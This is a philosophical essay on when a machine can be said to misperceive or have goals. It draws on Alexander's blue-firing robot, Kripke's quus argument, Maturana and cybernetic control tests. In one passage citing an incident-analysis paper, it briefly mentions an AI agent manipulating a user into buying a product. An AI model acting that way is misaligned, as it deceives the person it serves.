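# Perceptual Error and Goals in Artificial Agents: What Behaviour Can Establish

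## What counts as a perceptual error in a machine

A system makes a perceptual error when it takes its surroundings to be other than they are because of how it senses them or processes what it senses. For example, a person might see a coat on a hook as an intruder. People now describe machines in the same way, saying that a camera system mistook one object for another or that a robot misjudged a gap. A person can usually say afterwards what they took the coat for, but with most machines an observer has only the inputs, the outputs and, given access, the mechanism in between. Philosophers and engineers disagree about which of these determines whether the machine made a mistake or merely did something nobody wanted.

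### A robot that fires at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander describes a small test case, a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot rolls forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera, and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels as it goes. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area of the image, and moves on. (Taken literally, this test would also pass a white wall, because white has as high a blue value as pure blue. Alexander evidently means a test that only blue-looking areas pass.) The program contains nothing else, so it has no model of what a laser does to an object, no memory of earlier shots, and no check on the camera.

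Anyone watching would conclude that the robot exists to destroy blue things. Alexander imagines it might be a surgical robot for killing cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a Department of Homeland Security machine for fighting terrorists in blue uniforms.

He then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of itself. The robot does not fire when its camera sweeps over the projector. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires and the beam passes through. This happens on every visit, although anyone who wanted less blue in the world would shoot the projector.

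The other complication is a lens over the camera that inverts colours. Inversion subtracts each red, green and blue value from 255, so pure yellow (255, 255, 0) becomes pure blue (0, 0, 255), and the robot fires at yellow things and passes blue ones by. It does not resist when someone fits the lens or correct its aim afterwards, because nothing in its program concerns lenses. Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which can learn exactly how a hologram projector works and notice that the lens has inverted its view, but the laser keeps firing as before.

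Whether the robot made an error depends on what the state that triggers the laser stands for. If it stands for "blue object over there", it is false with both the hologram and the lens. If it stands for "blue light coming from over there", it is true of the hologram, which does send out blue light, but false with the lens on, because the light leaving the object is yellow. If it stands for "blue light at the sensor", it is true both times and the robot made no error. The program only compares a number with a threshold, so it doesn't determine which reading is correct.

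### Broken parts, false states and bad results

People use the word "error" for at least four things here: a broken part, a misleading input, a false internal state, and an outcome that somebody did not want. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but they don't have to. If the turret jams, a part has broken, but the robot may still register every object correctly. The hologram is a misleading input, but the side module can receive the same blue light without forming a false internal state. When the robot shoots a visitor in blue clothes, every part works and the clothes really are blue, so only the outcome is wrong. And if the designers had also wanted the yellow object behind the lens gone, a false state would have produced an outcome that nobody minded.

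An internal state is false when its meaning does not match its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The target of the person's brain state on this occasion is the paper, but the state means cat, so the person has misrepresented the paper. The robot's state and its target are easy to find. The state is the number that passed the threshold, and the target is whatever the laser points at. But nobody has yet said what the state means, and without a meaning it cannot misrepresent its target.

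The philosopher Josefa Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, uses a fall on some steps to distinguish misperception from mechanical breakdown. There are twelve steps outside a house, but an optical illusion makes them look like ten, and a person falls. The person has misrepresented the steps even though their eyes and brain are working properly. If arthritis had caused the fall, the person might have perceived all twelve steps correctly, and the fault would lie in the joints. Malfunction and misperception can also occur together, as when sudden neural damage gives someone double vision and the double vision causes the fall. So malfunction is neither necessary nor sufficient for misperception, at least in people.

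Philosophers dispute whether this carries over to simpler systems. Toribio discusses John Haugeland's example of a bird species that avoids yellow butterflies, having evolved where most of them are poisonous. One day a healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare harmless one. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous butterfly, since the bird's response can mean only whatever normally triggers it. Toribio disagrees. The species has come to use yellow as a sign of poison when finding food, and here the sign misleads the bird, which may go hungry, though nothing in the bird has malfunctioned. She calls this "mindless misrepresentation". She distinguishes it from errors for which someone is answerable, such as that of a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and Paris larger than St. Louis, but still asserts that St. Louis is larger than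 London.

The blue-firing robot could at most make the mindless kind of error, since its firing program can't give reasons. But Toribio's reply to Haugeland depends on the bird having a task of its own, finding food, which matters to the bird whether or not anyone is watching. It is not clear that the robot has such a task, since destroying blue uniforms matters to the Department of Homeland Security.

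The lens also makes it unclear where the machine ends. If the lens is part of the robot, one of the robot's own parts distorts the image, but if it is part of the surroundings, the robot is intact and has a deceptive view. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of agents built on large language models, lists lens distortion under "sensor malfunction", next to signal drift in motion sensors, and treats both as causes of "perception hallucinations". The same heading also covers agents that encode their input poorly, though nothing in them need be broken. This grouping is reasonable for someone who has to fix the causes, but it doesn't separate breakdown from misperception.

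*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) defines misperception as information that an agent loses when it summarises its observations internally, so that the agent's model of rewards and of how the world changes no longer matches the environment. The paper notes that this definition is ambiguous until someone specifies the line between agent and environment. Alexander's lens fits the definition awkwardly wherever that line is drawn. A perfect inverting lens loses no information, since a second inversion would restore the image, and the problem arises because the program does not correct for the lens.

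### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950) drew a similar distinction decades earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when he answered the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing thought the complaint confused two kinds of mistake. "Errors of functioning" are mechanical or electrical faults that make a machine depart from its design. Philosophers like to ignore these and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions that cannot break down and so, in this sense, never make mistakes. "Errors of conclusion" arise only when a machine's outputs have a meaning. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may be working perfectly, but what it types is false. Turing's more ordinary example is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, a method that sometimes leads to false results even when the machine carries it out correctly.

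The hologram involves no error of functioning, and neither does the lens if it counts as part of the surroundings and "design" means the program. If "design" means what the Department of Homeland Security intended, the answer is less clear. It is harder to say whether they involve errors of conclusion, because a laser shot is not a sentence. Turing wrote that such errors can arise only when "some meaning is attached to the output signals", but he did not say who or what attaches it. He hardly needed to for typed equations, since mathematics supplies their meaning, but the difficulty with the robot is to say who or what gives its laser shots meaning.

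His distinction is also useful in real cases. In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system at an American high school raised an alert over a student who was holding a bag of crisps, and police handcuffed him. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the harm to "the AI system's malfunction". Omnilert, which operates the system and has an obvious interest in defending it, said that "the process functioned as intended", according to a press report headed *High school's AI security system confuses Doritos bag for a possible firearm*. Both statements can be partly right. Neither account identifies a broken component, so there may have been no error of functioning, but there was an error of conclusion if the alert meant "gun", as the people who received it surely took it to. The handcuffing also depended on what people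 did after the alert. The school's security department had reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this at first and told the school's resource officer, who called the police.

### Does behaviour make it true, or only suggest it?

People who did not build a machine mostly judge it by behavioural criteria, meaning tests that use only its inputs, outputs and circumstances, including its responses to deliberate changes. One such test is to fit the lens and watch where the laser points. Suppose the robot behaved, in every such test anyone could devise, exactly like something that mistakes yellow objects for blue ones. Its behaviour might *ground* the claim that it misperceives, meaning that the behaviour makes the claim true, as having three straight sides makes a figure a triangle. Or its behaviour might only be *evidence* for the claim, as a wet pavement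 is evidence of rain. In that case something else makes the claim true, perhaps an internal state or the purpose of whoever built the robot.

Psychologists and philosophers have had a version of this argument about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes a loose attitude from a doctrine. The attitude, which hardly anyone objects to, is that attributing a state of mind requires behavioural evidence. The doctrine, analytical behaviourism, is that believing it will rain, for example, is just a tendency to behave in certain ways. The entry calls the step from the attitude to the doctrine short and in some ways appealing, since people learn words like "believe" and "desire" in close connection with what others do.

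Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, sets out what he considers the most telling objection to equating a mental state with a tendency to behave in a certain way. His example is Brad, who flies into jealous behaviour with little provocation. Ordinarily one would say that Brad's jealousy causes the behaviour. But if his jealousy just is the tendency to behave that way, it cannot be the cause, because nothing causes itself. Likewise, anyone who says that the robot fired *because* it misperceived the object cannot also hold that misperceiving the object is nothing more than a tendency to fire at such things. A behaviourist can reply by giving up the "because", as analytical behaviourists did for human belief, though most people who investigate a failure want to keep it.

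Alexander's robot suggests that better knowledge of the brain may not settle such questions about people. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes the robot's entire program, yet readers still disagreed in the comments about what such a machine wants, or whether the question is worth asking. A later post, *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, changes only the robot's history, so that it learned to fire through training that rewarded it for blasting blue objects instead of being given a hand-written rule. The post suggests that the robot then does look like a blue-minimiser, just a badly designed one. If the trained and hand-programmed robots behave identically in every circumstance, anyone who gives different verdicts on them has already decided that behaviour is not what makes the verdict true.

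### Why perception and goals come as a pair

We cannot use behaviour to identify what an agent perceives without also considering its goals. Behaviour is evidence of a belief only if we assume something about the agent's desires, and the reverse is also true. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm made this argument against analytical behaviourism in 1957, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a dental appointment. A patient who arrives at two o'clock shows that he believes his appointment is at two only if he wants to be there on time. If he is trying to avoid the dentist, the same arrival suggests that he thinks the appointment is at some other hour.

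Whether the robot with the lens on has made a perceptual error also depends on its goal. If its goal is to shoot blue things, it shoots at a yellow object because it falsely perceives the object as blue. If its goal is to shoot whatever its camera registers as blue, it has perceived nothing falsely and has achieved its goal. An observer with a record of the shots needs to establish either the robot's goal or what it perceives before inferring much about the other from the record.

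Practical schemes for classifying failures tend not to separate perceptual errors from wrong goals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines "cognitive errors" as flaws or breakdowns in an agent's function that lead it to fail at the intended task. The category covers both an agent that misreads crucial information and one that tries to manipulate a user into buying a product when its job was to find one that suits the user's needs. The paper states that it does not assume human-like cognition. This broad category may be good enough for spotting patterns across incidents. But the agent that misread may have been pursuing the right task with a wrong picture of the world, while the manipulative agent may have understood the situation correctly and pursued a different goal. If so, the two failures need different explanations and probably different repairs.

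There are four competing views of what makes it true that a machine got something wrong. The first is that error exists only in relation to what a designer, user or onlooker expected or wanted, and Alexander's conclusion about his robot comes close to this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that whether a system is in error depends on the best interpretation of its behaviour, which is the one that predicts it most successfully by treating the system as acting rationally on beliefs and desires. Defenders of teleosemantics, a family of theories about how internal states come to mean anything, say that a state is in error when it fails to do what it was selected or designed to do. A fourth group of philosophers counts something as an error for the machine only if the machine could detect it without an outside judge.

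## The view that error lies in the observer's expectations

At the end of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander concludes that the mistake was ours. The robot is a "behavior-executor" that only carries out its program and doesn't minimise anything. One could keep describing it as a minimiser by adding conditions, so that it minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except in the case of holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, in which a curve is fitted so closely to the existing data points that it doesn't help predict the next one. The real goal belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and Alexander calls crediting the robot with it "a confusion of levels".

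If the robot has no goal, it cannot fail at one, and the error lies with whoever expected it to destroy blue things. Alexander imagines that the robot's intelligent side module had decided it was on a quest to destroy blue objects, and that it feels horror and shame on finding that it now shoots yellow ones. But the module had no access to the program and learned about the robot by watching it, as we did, so it too is an observer whose expectations were wrong.

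One reader replied to Alexander that the robot may have a function within the department, that of eliminating blue objects, but that nobody could discover a function in the robot by itself. On this reader's view, which draws heavily on Dennett, a goal ascription is good only while it predicts what the robot will do. "It destroys blue things" predicts well until someone fits the colour-inverting lens. After that it predicts badly, so we have to correct our description, while the robot has nothing to correct.

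### Predicting and requiring

"Expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". A commuter may expect the 8:15 train to be late, since it usually is, and still expect the railway to run it on time.

If error is a failed prediction, the robot stops making errors as soon as we learn about the lens, because we then predict that it will shoot yellow things. The department's robot would still be shooting the wrong objects. Pleasant surprises would also count as errors, such as the robot one day shooting the hologram projector. We can therefore use the reader's reply to decide when to give up a description, but it is a poor account of error. The better version of the view defines error by requirements, so that an output is wrong when it departs from what some designer, user or onlooker wanted of the machine.

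Alexander's argument for this view depends on how simple his robot is internally. Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, proposed a robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that firing at a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and it prefers fewer blue cells. When this robot shoots the hologram, the cell stays blue, so the robot's own prediction fails. It is hard to see why that failure should exist only for the people watching. Extending the view to machines in general therefore requires a more general argument.

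### Maturana: the dog, the student and the pilot

The biologist Humberto Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, defines a structure-specified system as one whose structure determines, at each moment, every change it can undergo. Outside events trigger these changes but do not determine what they will be. Maturana had living things chiefly in mind, which he and Francisco Varela described as networks that continually produce their own components. But he also held that science can study only structure-specified systems, so the definition covers robots too. Light passes through the lens and triggers a change in the camera, and everything after that follows from how the robot is built. On this account, even the failed prediction in Wei Dai's robot is a change of state that we have chosen to call a prediction.

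Maturana describes a dog that takes a slipper to play with, and an observer who says that the dog doesn't know what slippers are for. In his second example, a teacher asks a student to measure the height of a tower with an altimeter, and the student uses the length of the altimeter to triangulate the tower. The teacher fails the student for not knowing physics. Maturana says that the dog properly handled a toy and the student properly handled a geometry problem, and that they are in error only with respect to the observer and the teacher. He concludes that "truth and falsity exist only in a referential domain defined by an observer."

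Maturana treats perception in the same way. He compares an organism to a pilot who lands in zero visibility by keeping the instrument readings within set limits. If friends congratulated the pilot on the landing, he could answer that he only controlled the readings, and that the flight existed for the people outside. Maturana thinks perception likewise belongs to an observer's description of an organism. If he is right, the blue-firing robot does not, strictly speaking, perceive anything, so it cannot misperceive.

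The same view can be applied to purpose. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, Maturana and Varela (1980) argue that we can understand how living things are organised without the notion of purpose. Some researchers with similar views are less sure. *Living systems* compares Maturana and Varela's approach with the closely related "enactive" one, which Varela helped to found, and finds that the two differ on whether talk of purpose belongs in the science of life.

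Maturana's premise is true of every physical system, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. If a thermometer has a bubble in its column and reads three degrees low, its structure fully explains the reading, but the reading is still wrong. His examples also somewhat favour his view, since the dog and the student have different aims from the people judging them and neither has misperceived anything. If the student instead misread an angle and reported 40 metres for a 50-metre tower, he would have failed at the task he set himself, whatever the teacher wanted. Maturana allows that a speaker's audience "could be himself", so he could answer that the student is then observing himself. That is a fair answer for the student, but it means the standard comes from the one who made the mistake, as opponents of the view already thought.

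### Harvey: who uses the representation?

Inman Harvey, of the University of Sussex, reaches a similar view from evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolve robot controllers instead of designing them, repeatedly keeping and varying the ones whose robots behave best. Harvey argues that representation requires someone to use one thing to represent another to somebody, as a cartographer uses a chart to represent a coastline to sailors. For a robot's internal state, the only candidates for the user and the audience seem to be the people studying the robot, unless we imagine a little person inside who reads the state. Harvey called a 2011 lecture on representation "Metaphorical homunculi: we don't really have little men inside our heads", according to Labhart (2014), in *ShanghAI Lectures*. If his argument is right, an internal state can misrepresent something only when someone is using it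 as a representation.

Bred controllers suit this argument well because nobody wrote the network, so nobody gave its states a meaning. An engineer who writes a program can at least say what each variable was meant to stand for. The experimenter did choose which behaviour to reward, so the robot's results can be judged against that choice.

The weak point is the assumption that a user has to be a person. In Alexander's robot, the routine that fires the laser uses the blue reading, and it isn't obvious why that use shouldn't count. Harvey's paper *Misrepresentations* is more conciliatory, suggesting that much of the controversy over internal representations comes from people using the word in different and often incompatible senses. That seems right to me, but it also weakens the four-party argument. Even if the argument is sound for charts, a robot's states may represent things in another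 sense.

 

### Kripke: which program is the machine running?

Saul Kripke's argument is more fundamental because it starts from machines whose purpose seems obvious. He sketched it in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016) reconstructs it in *Kripke on Functionalism* from a transcript of one lecture. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, roughly the theory that to have a mind is to be organised in the right way, as a computer is when it runs a program. But his argument applies to any claim that a machine has gone wrong.

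Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains it with an odd function that Kripke invented and called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a machine has only ever received numbers below 57 and has always printed their sum. Its record fits addition and "quaddition" equally well, where quaddition gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Someone now enters 68 and 57, and the machine prints 5. It could be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine.

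Whether printing 5 is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is supposed to be running, and that is what we were trying to find out. Finding a stuck gear wouldn't settle this, since under some eccentric program the gear is supposed to stick there. This is less far-fetched than it sounds because, as a commenter on Feser's post points out, people design fuses to blow.

Asking what the machine would have printed if nothing had gone wrong also does not help, because we need to know the program to say what counts as going wrong. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle. We must idealise a machine's behaviour to tell which function it computes, but we cannot do so without already knowing the function.

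If we stop idealising and count everything the machine would really do, including breaking down, then no machine multiplies, because every real machine has limited storage and eventually wears out. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No calculator's actual answers will ever show whether it computes multiplication or nultiplication.

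Burgess states the result in terms of grammar. "The machine is malfunctioning" is short for "the machine is malfunctioning as an implementation of program T", although it looks like a description of one object. We rarely notice the missing part because we know the intentions of the people who make calculators. If a calculator fell from the sky, there would be no designer to ask, and on Kripke's view nothing in its physical make-up would settle whether it was malfunctioning.

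Several commenters on Feser's post object that an engineer could open the machine and look. This has some force against the quus example, since a circuit that nowhere treats 57 as special is an implausible candidate for quaddition. But the same problem arises in real computers with ordinary functions. An eight-bit register can store the numbers from 0 to 255, and if it starts again from zero after 255, adding 200 and 100 gives 44. Programmers sometimes want this result, but it is an error if they want ordinary addition. An engineer who inspects the circuit can therefore predict the 44 and still not know whether it is a fault.

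Philosophers have also questioned how much freedom there is in choosing which program a machine runs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system implements every program of a certain simple kind. That rules out some programs, but Kripke's argument requires only that two remain possible. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, responds more directly to Kripke, arguing that the standard account of computing needs only a very minor addition to avoid the circularity. Burgess raises the possibility, though he finds it hard to believe, that some functions are more natural than others regardless of what anyone thinks, so that a machine close to both addition and quaddition is adding. Even if that is right, it may not help with the eight-bit register, because arithmetic that wraps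 round is also an established part of mathematics.

### From the program to what its states mean

Kripke's argument is about malfunction, but a machine can misperceive without malfunctioning. Perceptual error depends on what the machine's states stand for, which is harder to explain without appealing to an observer than malfunction is, even for someone who thinks that the machine's program is a physical fact.

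Dewhurst defends this combination in *Rejecting the Received View*. He considers a circuit that outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1, the circuit computes AND, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts means 0, the same circuit computes OR. Dewhurst thinks that an engineer can describe how the circuit handles its voltages without choosing between these readings, so the computation is objective, but what the voltages represent is relative to an outside observer. He makes the same point with an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, in which two computers have identical internal processing, but people use one to play chess and the other to predict the stock market.

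Dewhurst admits that this is only the beginning of an argument. It is also less convincing for robots than for desktop computers. Only a user who reads its output as moves connects the chess computer to a chessboard, whereas the blue-firing robot has a camera and a laser pointed at the world. Those connections might help determine what counts as an error, a role Dewhurst gives to the observer. They don't obviously determine it completely, since the camera responds to blue light from uniforms and holograms alike.

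### By whose expectation is the observer wrong?

An expectation is a state of the observer, and it can be wrong too. Suppose an onlooker wears colour-inverting glasses while she watches the robot, which has its lens on. The robot fires at a yellow object, which looks blue to her, so the robot does what she expects. If error exists only relative to someone's expectation, then she is wrong only relative to a second observer, who is right or wrong only relative to a third, and so on.

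Maturana's theory does little to stop this regress, because he applies it to observers as well. *Distinguishing the Observer* interprets an expectation as a past experience that an organism projects onto what it has not yet experienced. An expectation is then another product of the organism's structure, and has no better claim to be about anything than the robot's blue reading. Maturana acknowledges the difficulty, remarking that he has denied objectivity by assuming it and asking, "What have I done?" He answers that observers can always step back and describe their own describing, with no limit in principle. This may be a fair account of how people talk, but it doesn't identify any observer whose expectation could make the robot's shot wrong.

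A defender can do better by returning to the difference between predicting and requiring. A requirement can set a standard without being true, just as the rules of chess make some moves illegal although they are neither true nor false. The department's demand that the robot shoot blue uniforms can likewise settle what counts as an error, and no further observer has to certify the demand. Burgess's analysis fits this well, since he allows that once we name the program, "malfunctioning as an implementation of program T" arguably does describe a physical property. People choose the standard, but whether the machine meets it is a fact about the world. The woman in the glasses shares everyone else's standard but is wrong about whether the robot met it.

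This stops the regress for requirements but leaves two problems. First, the woman has made a perceptual error of her own, and nobody designed her to a specification. Second, the department's demand has to be about something definite, such as uniforms that are blue rather than uniforms that look blue to the camera. Kripke's question of what makes it true that someone meant one and not the other then comes up again for the official who wrote the specification. Even if nobody has to check the official's demand, the defender still has to say what gives it its content.

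### When observers disagree

Suppose a saboteur fitted the lens to make the robot destroy yellow objects. The department would count the next shot as an error, and the saboteur would count it as a success. Both can be right if error is relative to an observer's expectations, just as a house can be on one person's left and another's right.

But the saboteur and the department would both say that the robot mistook a yellow object for a blue one, and the saboteur's plan depended on that mistake. So the perceptual error cannot consist in the shot disappointing somebody. A defender of the view has to separate the standard for what the robot achieves from the standard for what its blue reading is supposed to indicate. The saboteur rejects the department's standard for results but relies on its standard for the reading.

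People will sometimes disagree about the second standard as well, and then the defender must either leave the disagreement unresolved or say whose standard counts. Kripke's argument supports using the designer's standard, but many machines have several designers. A computer scientist commenting on Feser's post notes that one company may supply a computer's basic instructions, another its operating system and a third its applications, and asks, "So who owns the meaning?" Dewhurst suggests that an account of what states represent could be objective relative to a community that agrees on how to read them. Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, describes science as working with a "standard observer", meaning anyone who can carry out the agreed procedure. This works well for settling whether an object is yellow, but it is less useful when two groups have different procedures because they want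 different things from the machine.

Machine errors can still be real on this view. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Lynne Rudder Baker argues that malfunctions are part of reality and not just of our concepts, though she holds that every artefact must have an intended function. A defender of the observer view can accept most of this. A debt exists only because of what people have agreed, but a passer-by can't cancel it by thinking differently. Likewise, if the department's intentions set the standard, the robot can fall short of it even when nobody is looking.

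### Can the view exempt people?

Maturana cannot say that machines get their standards from people and that people have their own, because in his theory the observer is as structure-specified as the dog. Kripke's argument seems more promising, since it already includes human designers with definite intentions, but brains have no human designer. Burgess says that without a revelation from a god who made it, the brain is "a piece of meat" that we could regard as running various programs. Natural selection doesn't obviously determine which program the brain runs either. Feser, following Buechner, argues that for any program selection might have given us, some alternative would have had equal survival value.

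Feser exempts people from this conclusion by holding that grasping abstract concepts is not a material process. Anyone who thinks people are physical systems needs another reason to exempt them.

Kripke's book makes the exemption even harder to defend, because its main argument is about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a sceptic who asks what makes it true that you have always meant addition by "plus" and not quaddition. Your past answers fit both, and so do any instructions you gave yourself, since the sceptic can reinterpret those. Your dispositions don't cover numbers too large for you to handle, and they show only what you would say, not what you ought to say. Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and on Wittgenstein's behalf he looks for a way to keep talking about meaning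 without the kind of facts the sceptic demanded. The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian's observation that arguments like the sceptic's, if they work, work against anything that is supposed to have content. If a person escapes the sceptic's argument, it must be because of some feature, and we can then fairly ask whether a machine could have that feature.

Commenters on Alexander's essay proposed that people differ from the robot because they care what they really want and can answer when asked about it. Another commenter replied by imagining a robot that answers thoughtfully, asks to defer to a wiser version of itself, and "then goes right back to zapping blue." Burgess wrote in 2016 that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. A language model can now answer that question fluently, but it remains to be shown what the word "multiplying" means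 in its answer, as Burgess says of his own.

The view can therefore hold for Alexander's robot without holding for people, because the robot's program contains nothing that looks like a standard of its own, and the department's intentions supply one. It is much harder to extend the view to all machines without also extending it to people. The view relies on the claims that a system's structure determines what it does and that its physical make-up does not settle which program it runs. These claims are about physical systems in general, so they apply to brains if they apply to robots.

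## Behavioural tests for whether a machine has a goal

If goals exist only in observers' descriptions, two people with different interests can credit the same machine with different goals without either being wrong. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by devising tests that should give the same result whoever runs them. The tests use only a machine's inputs and outputs, so they don't require knowing what the designer built it for. They are relevant to perceptual error because an observer who knows what an agent wants can often work out what it believes, as with the patient and his dental appointment.

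### Purpose as steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known early attempt at a behavioural test for goals. Wiener and Bigelow had worked on feedback systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The paper defines behaviour as "any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings" and proposes studying it by comparing an object's output with its input while ignoring its internal structure.

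They then sorted behaviour into classes. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Otherwise it is random. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the movement as it happens. Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows a source. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the path of the stone as well as that of the target.

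Rosenblueth and his colleagues had negative feedback in mind, in which an object adjusts its behaviour to reduce the distance that remains between it and its goal (the "margin of error"). A homing torpedo works like this, but a frog's strike at a fly is over before any signal from the fly could correct it. They still counted the strike as purposeful, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Perhaps they meant only that the frog has to see the fly before it strikes.

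This classification separates a machine's purpose from its designer's. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock is not purposeful in this sense because its movement does not head towards any final condition. Nor is a gun, which people can fire at random. The homing torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful". But the definition requires only that someone *may interpret* the behaviour as directed to a goal, so whether a machine has a purpose still seems to depend partly on the observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the definition was vague but kept the concept because they found it useful.

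"Error" in this theory means distance from a goal, and it can grow without any misperception. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth. He may see the glass perfectly well throughout, but his hand swings further and further to each side until the water spills. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compared this to a machine that overcorrects, so that each correction produces a larger error than the last.

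### Looking for what does not exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every part of the 1943 paper's account. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a rock in a stream is behaving, because the water moves past it. The paper never defined "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on the word. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless machine without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

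His most damaging objection was that people often look for things that don't exist, while the 1943 definition requires some other object or event for the behaving object to reach. An alchemist might spend forty years seeking the philosopher's stone. His work is obviously purposeful, yet there is no stone for him to reach and no signal from it to guide him.

The same difficulty affects machines. Suppose a torpedo that homes in on engine noise follows a noisy decoy. If its goal is whatever sends the signals that guide it, its goal is the decoy and it has made no mistake. To say that the decoy fooled it, we have to assume its goal is to hit a ship, even though there may be no ship nearby.

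Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". One of their examples, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, is a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a driver.

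This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only living things can have purposes, but it doesn't help with the alchemist, because the example includes a man to run down. They also complained that Taylor had not said what he thought purpose was. Taylor then defined purpose in terms of desire and belief, using "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold. This account covers the alchemist, who wants the stone and falsely believes that his experiments will produce it. But it doesn't provide a behavioural test, because we would have to infer the desire and the belief together from behaviour.

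Another solution, from control theory, is to describe the goal as a set value for something the system senses. The torpedo might steer to keep the noise equally loud on its left and right. It can do that whether the noise comes from a ship or a decoy.

### The test for the controlled variable

The engineer William Powers built a theory of human behaviour on the idea that organisms vary what they do to keep what they sense near a set value. *Living Control Systems* (1989) collects some of his papers. The quantity that a system holds steady in this way is its controlled variable, and there is a procedure for finding it. In the cistern of a flush toilet, for example, the controlled variable is the water level. A float rests on the water, and when the water drops, the float drops with it and opens a valve that lets more water in.

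1. Guess the controlled variable. Here the guess is the water level.
2. Predict what a disturbance would do if nothing opposed it. If someone holds the flush lever down slightly, so that half a litre escapes each minute, the cistern should be two litres short after four minutes.
3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the cistern is two litres short, nothing opposed the disturbance and the guess was probably wrong. If the level has hardly moved, something opposed it, and the next job is to find out what.
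5. Block the sensor and try again. If someone ties the float up at its usual height and the level now falls as predicted, the system was using the float to control it. If the level still holds steady, something else is responsible.

The last step rules out some systems that only appear to have goals. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, so it opposes disturbances, but it has no sensor to block. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's behavioural marks of a goal were that a system can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and that it keeps doing so despite disturbances. To exclude the marble, he needed a further condition, which Okasha (2022) calls "somewhat obscure" in *Goal Attributions in Biology*.

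A controlled variable usually changes along with others, so one disturbance is rarely enough to identify it. If we put a brick in a cistern, the cistern fills to the same level with less water, so it does not control the amount of water. If we hang a small weight on the float, the float sits deeper and the cistern fills higher, so the water level is not quite the controlled variable either. The cistern controls the height of the float, which normally rises and falls with the water level.

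Biologists can face the same choice between closely related variables. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that they keep the light around them roughly constant. The benefit may be something else that varies with light, such as safety from predators. If so, plankton under a lamp would keep the light constant but lose the benefit. The test identifies what a system controls, which may differ from the benefit of controlling it.

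### Whether the blue-firing robot passes

Readers of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* disagreed about whether Alexander's robot controls anything. One suggested that a follower of Powers would say its goal was to minimise its own perception of blue, but doubted that description because the robot is programmed only to scan and shoot. Another objected that a robot with that goal would find a mirror and fire at its own camera, so it would never see blue again. Someone replied that a system need not pursue its goal efficiently. Another reader remarked that blue aliens who fed on laser light would think the robot was an automatic baby feeder.

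Suppose we guess that the robot controls the amount of blue in its camera image. We can test this by bringing in a blue uniform, which should leave a blue patch in the image if nothing opposes it. The robot fires and, if the laser chars the cloth, the patch disappears. When we cover the camera, the robot stops firing and blue objects pile up. With the inverting lens on, it removes yellow objects and leaves blue ones. So the robot appears to control the camera's blue reading rather than the number of blue objects.

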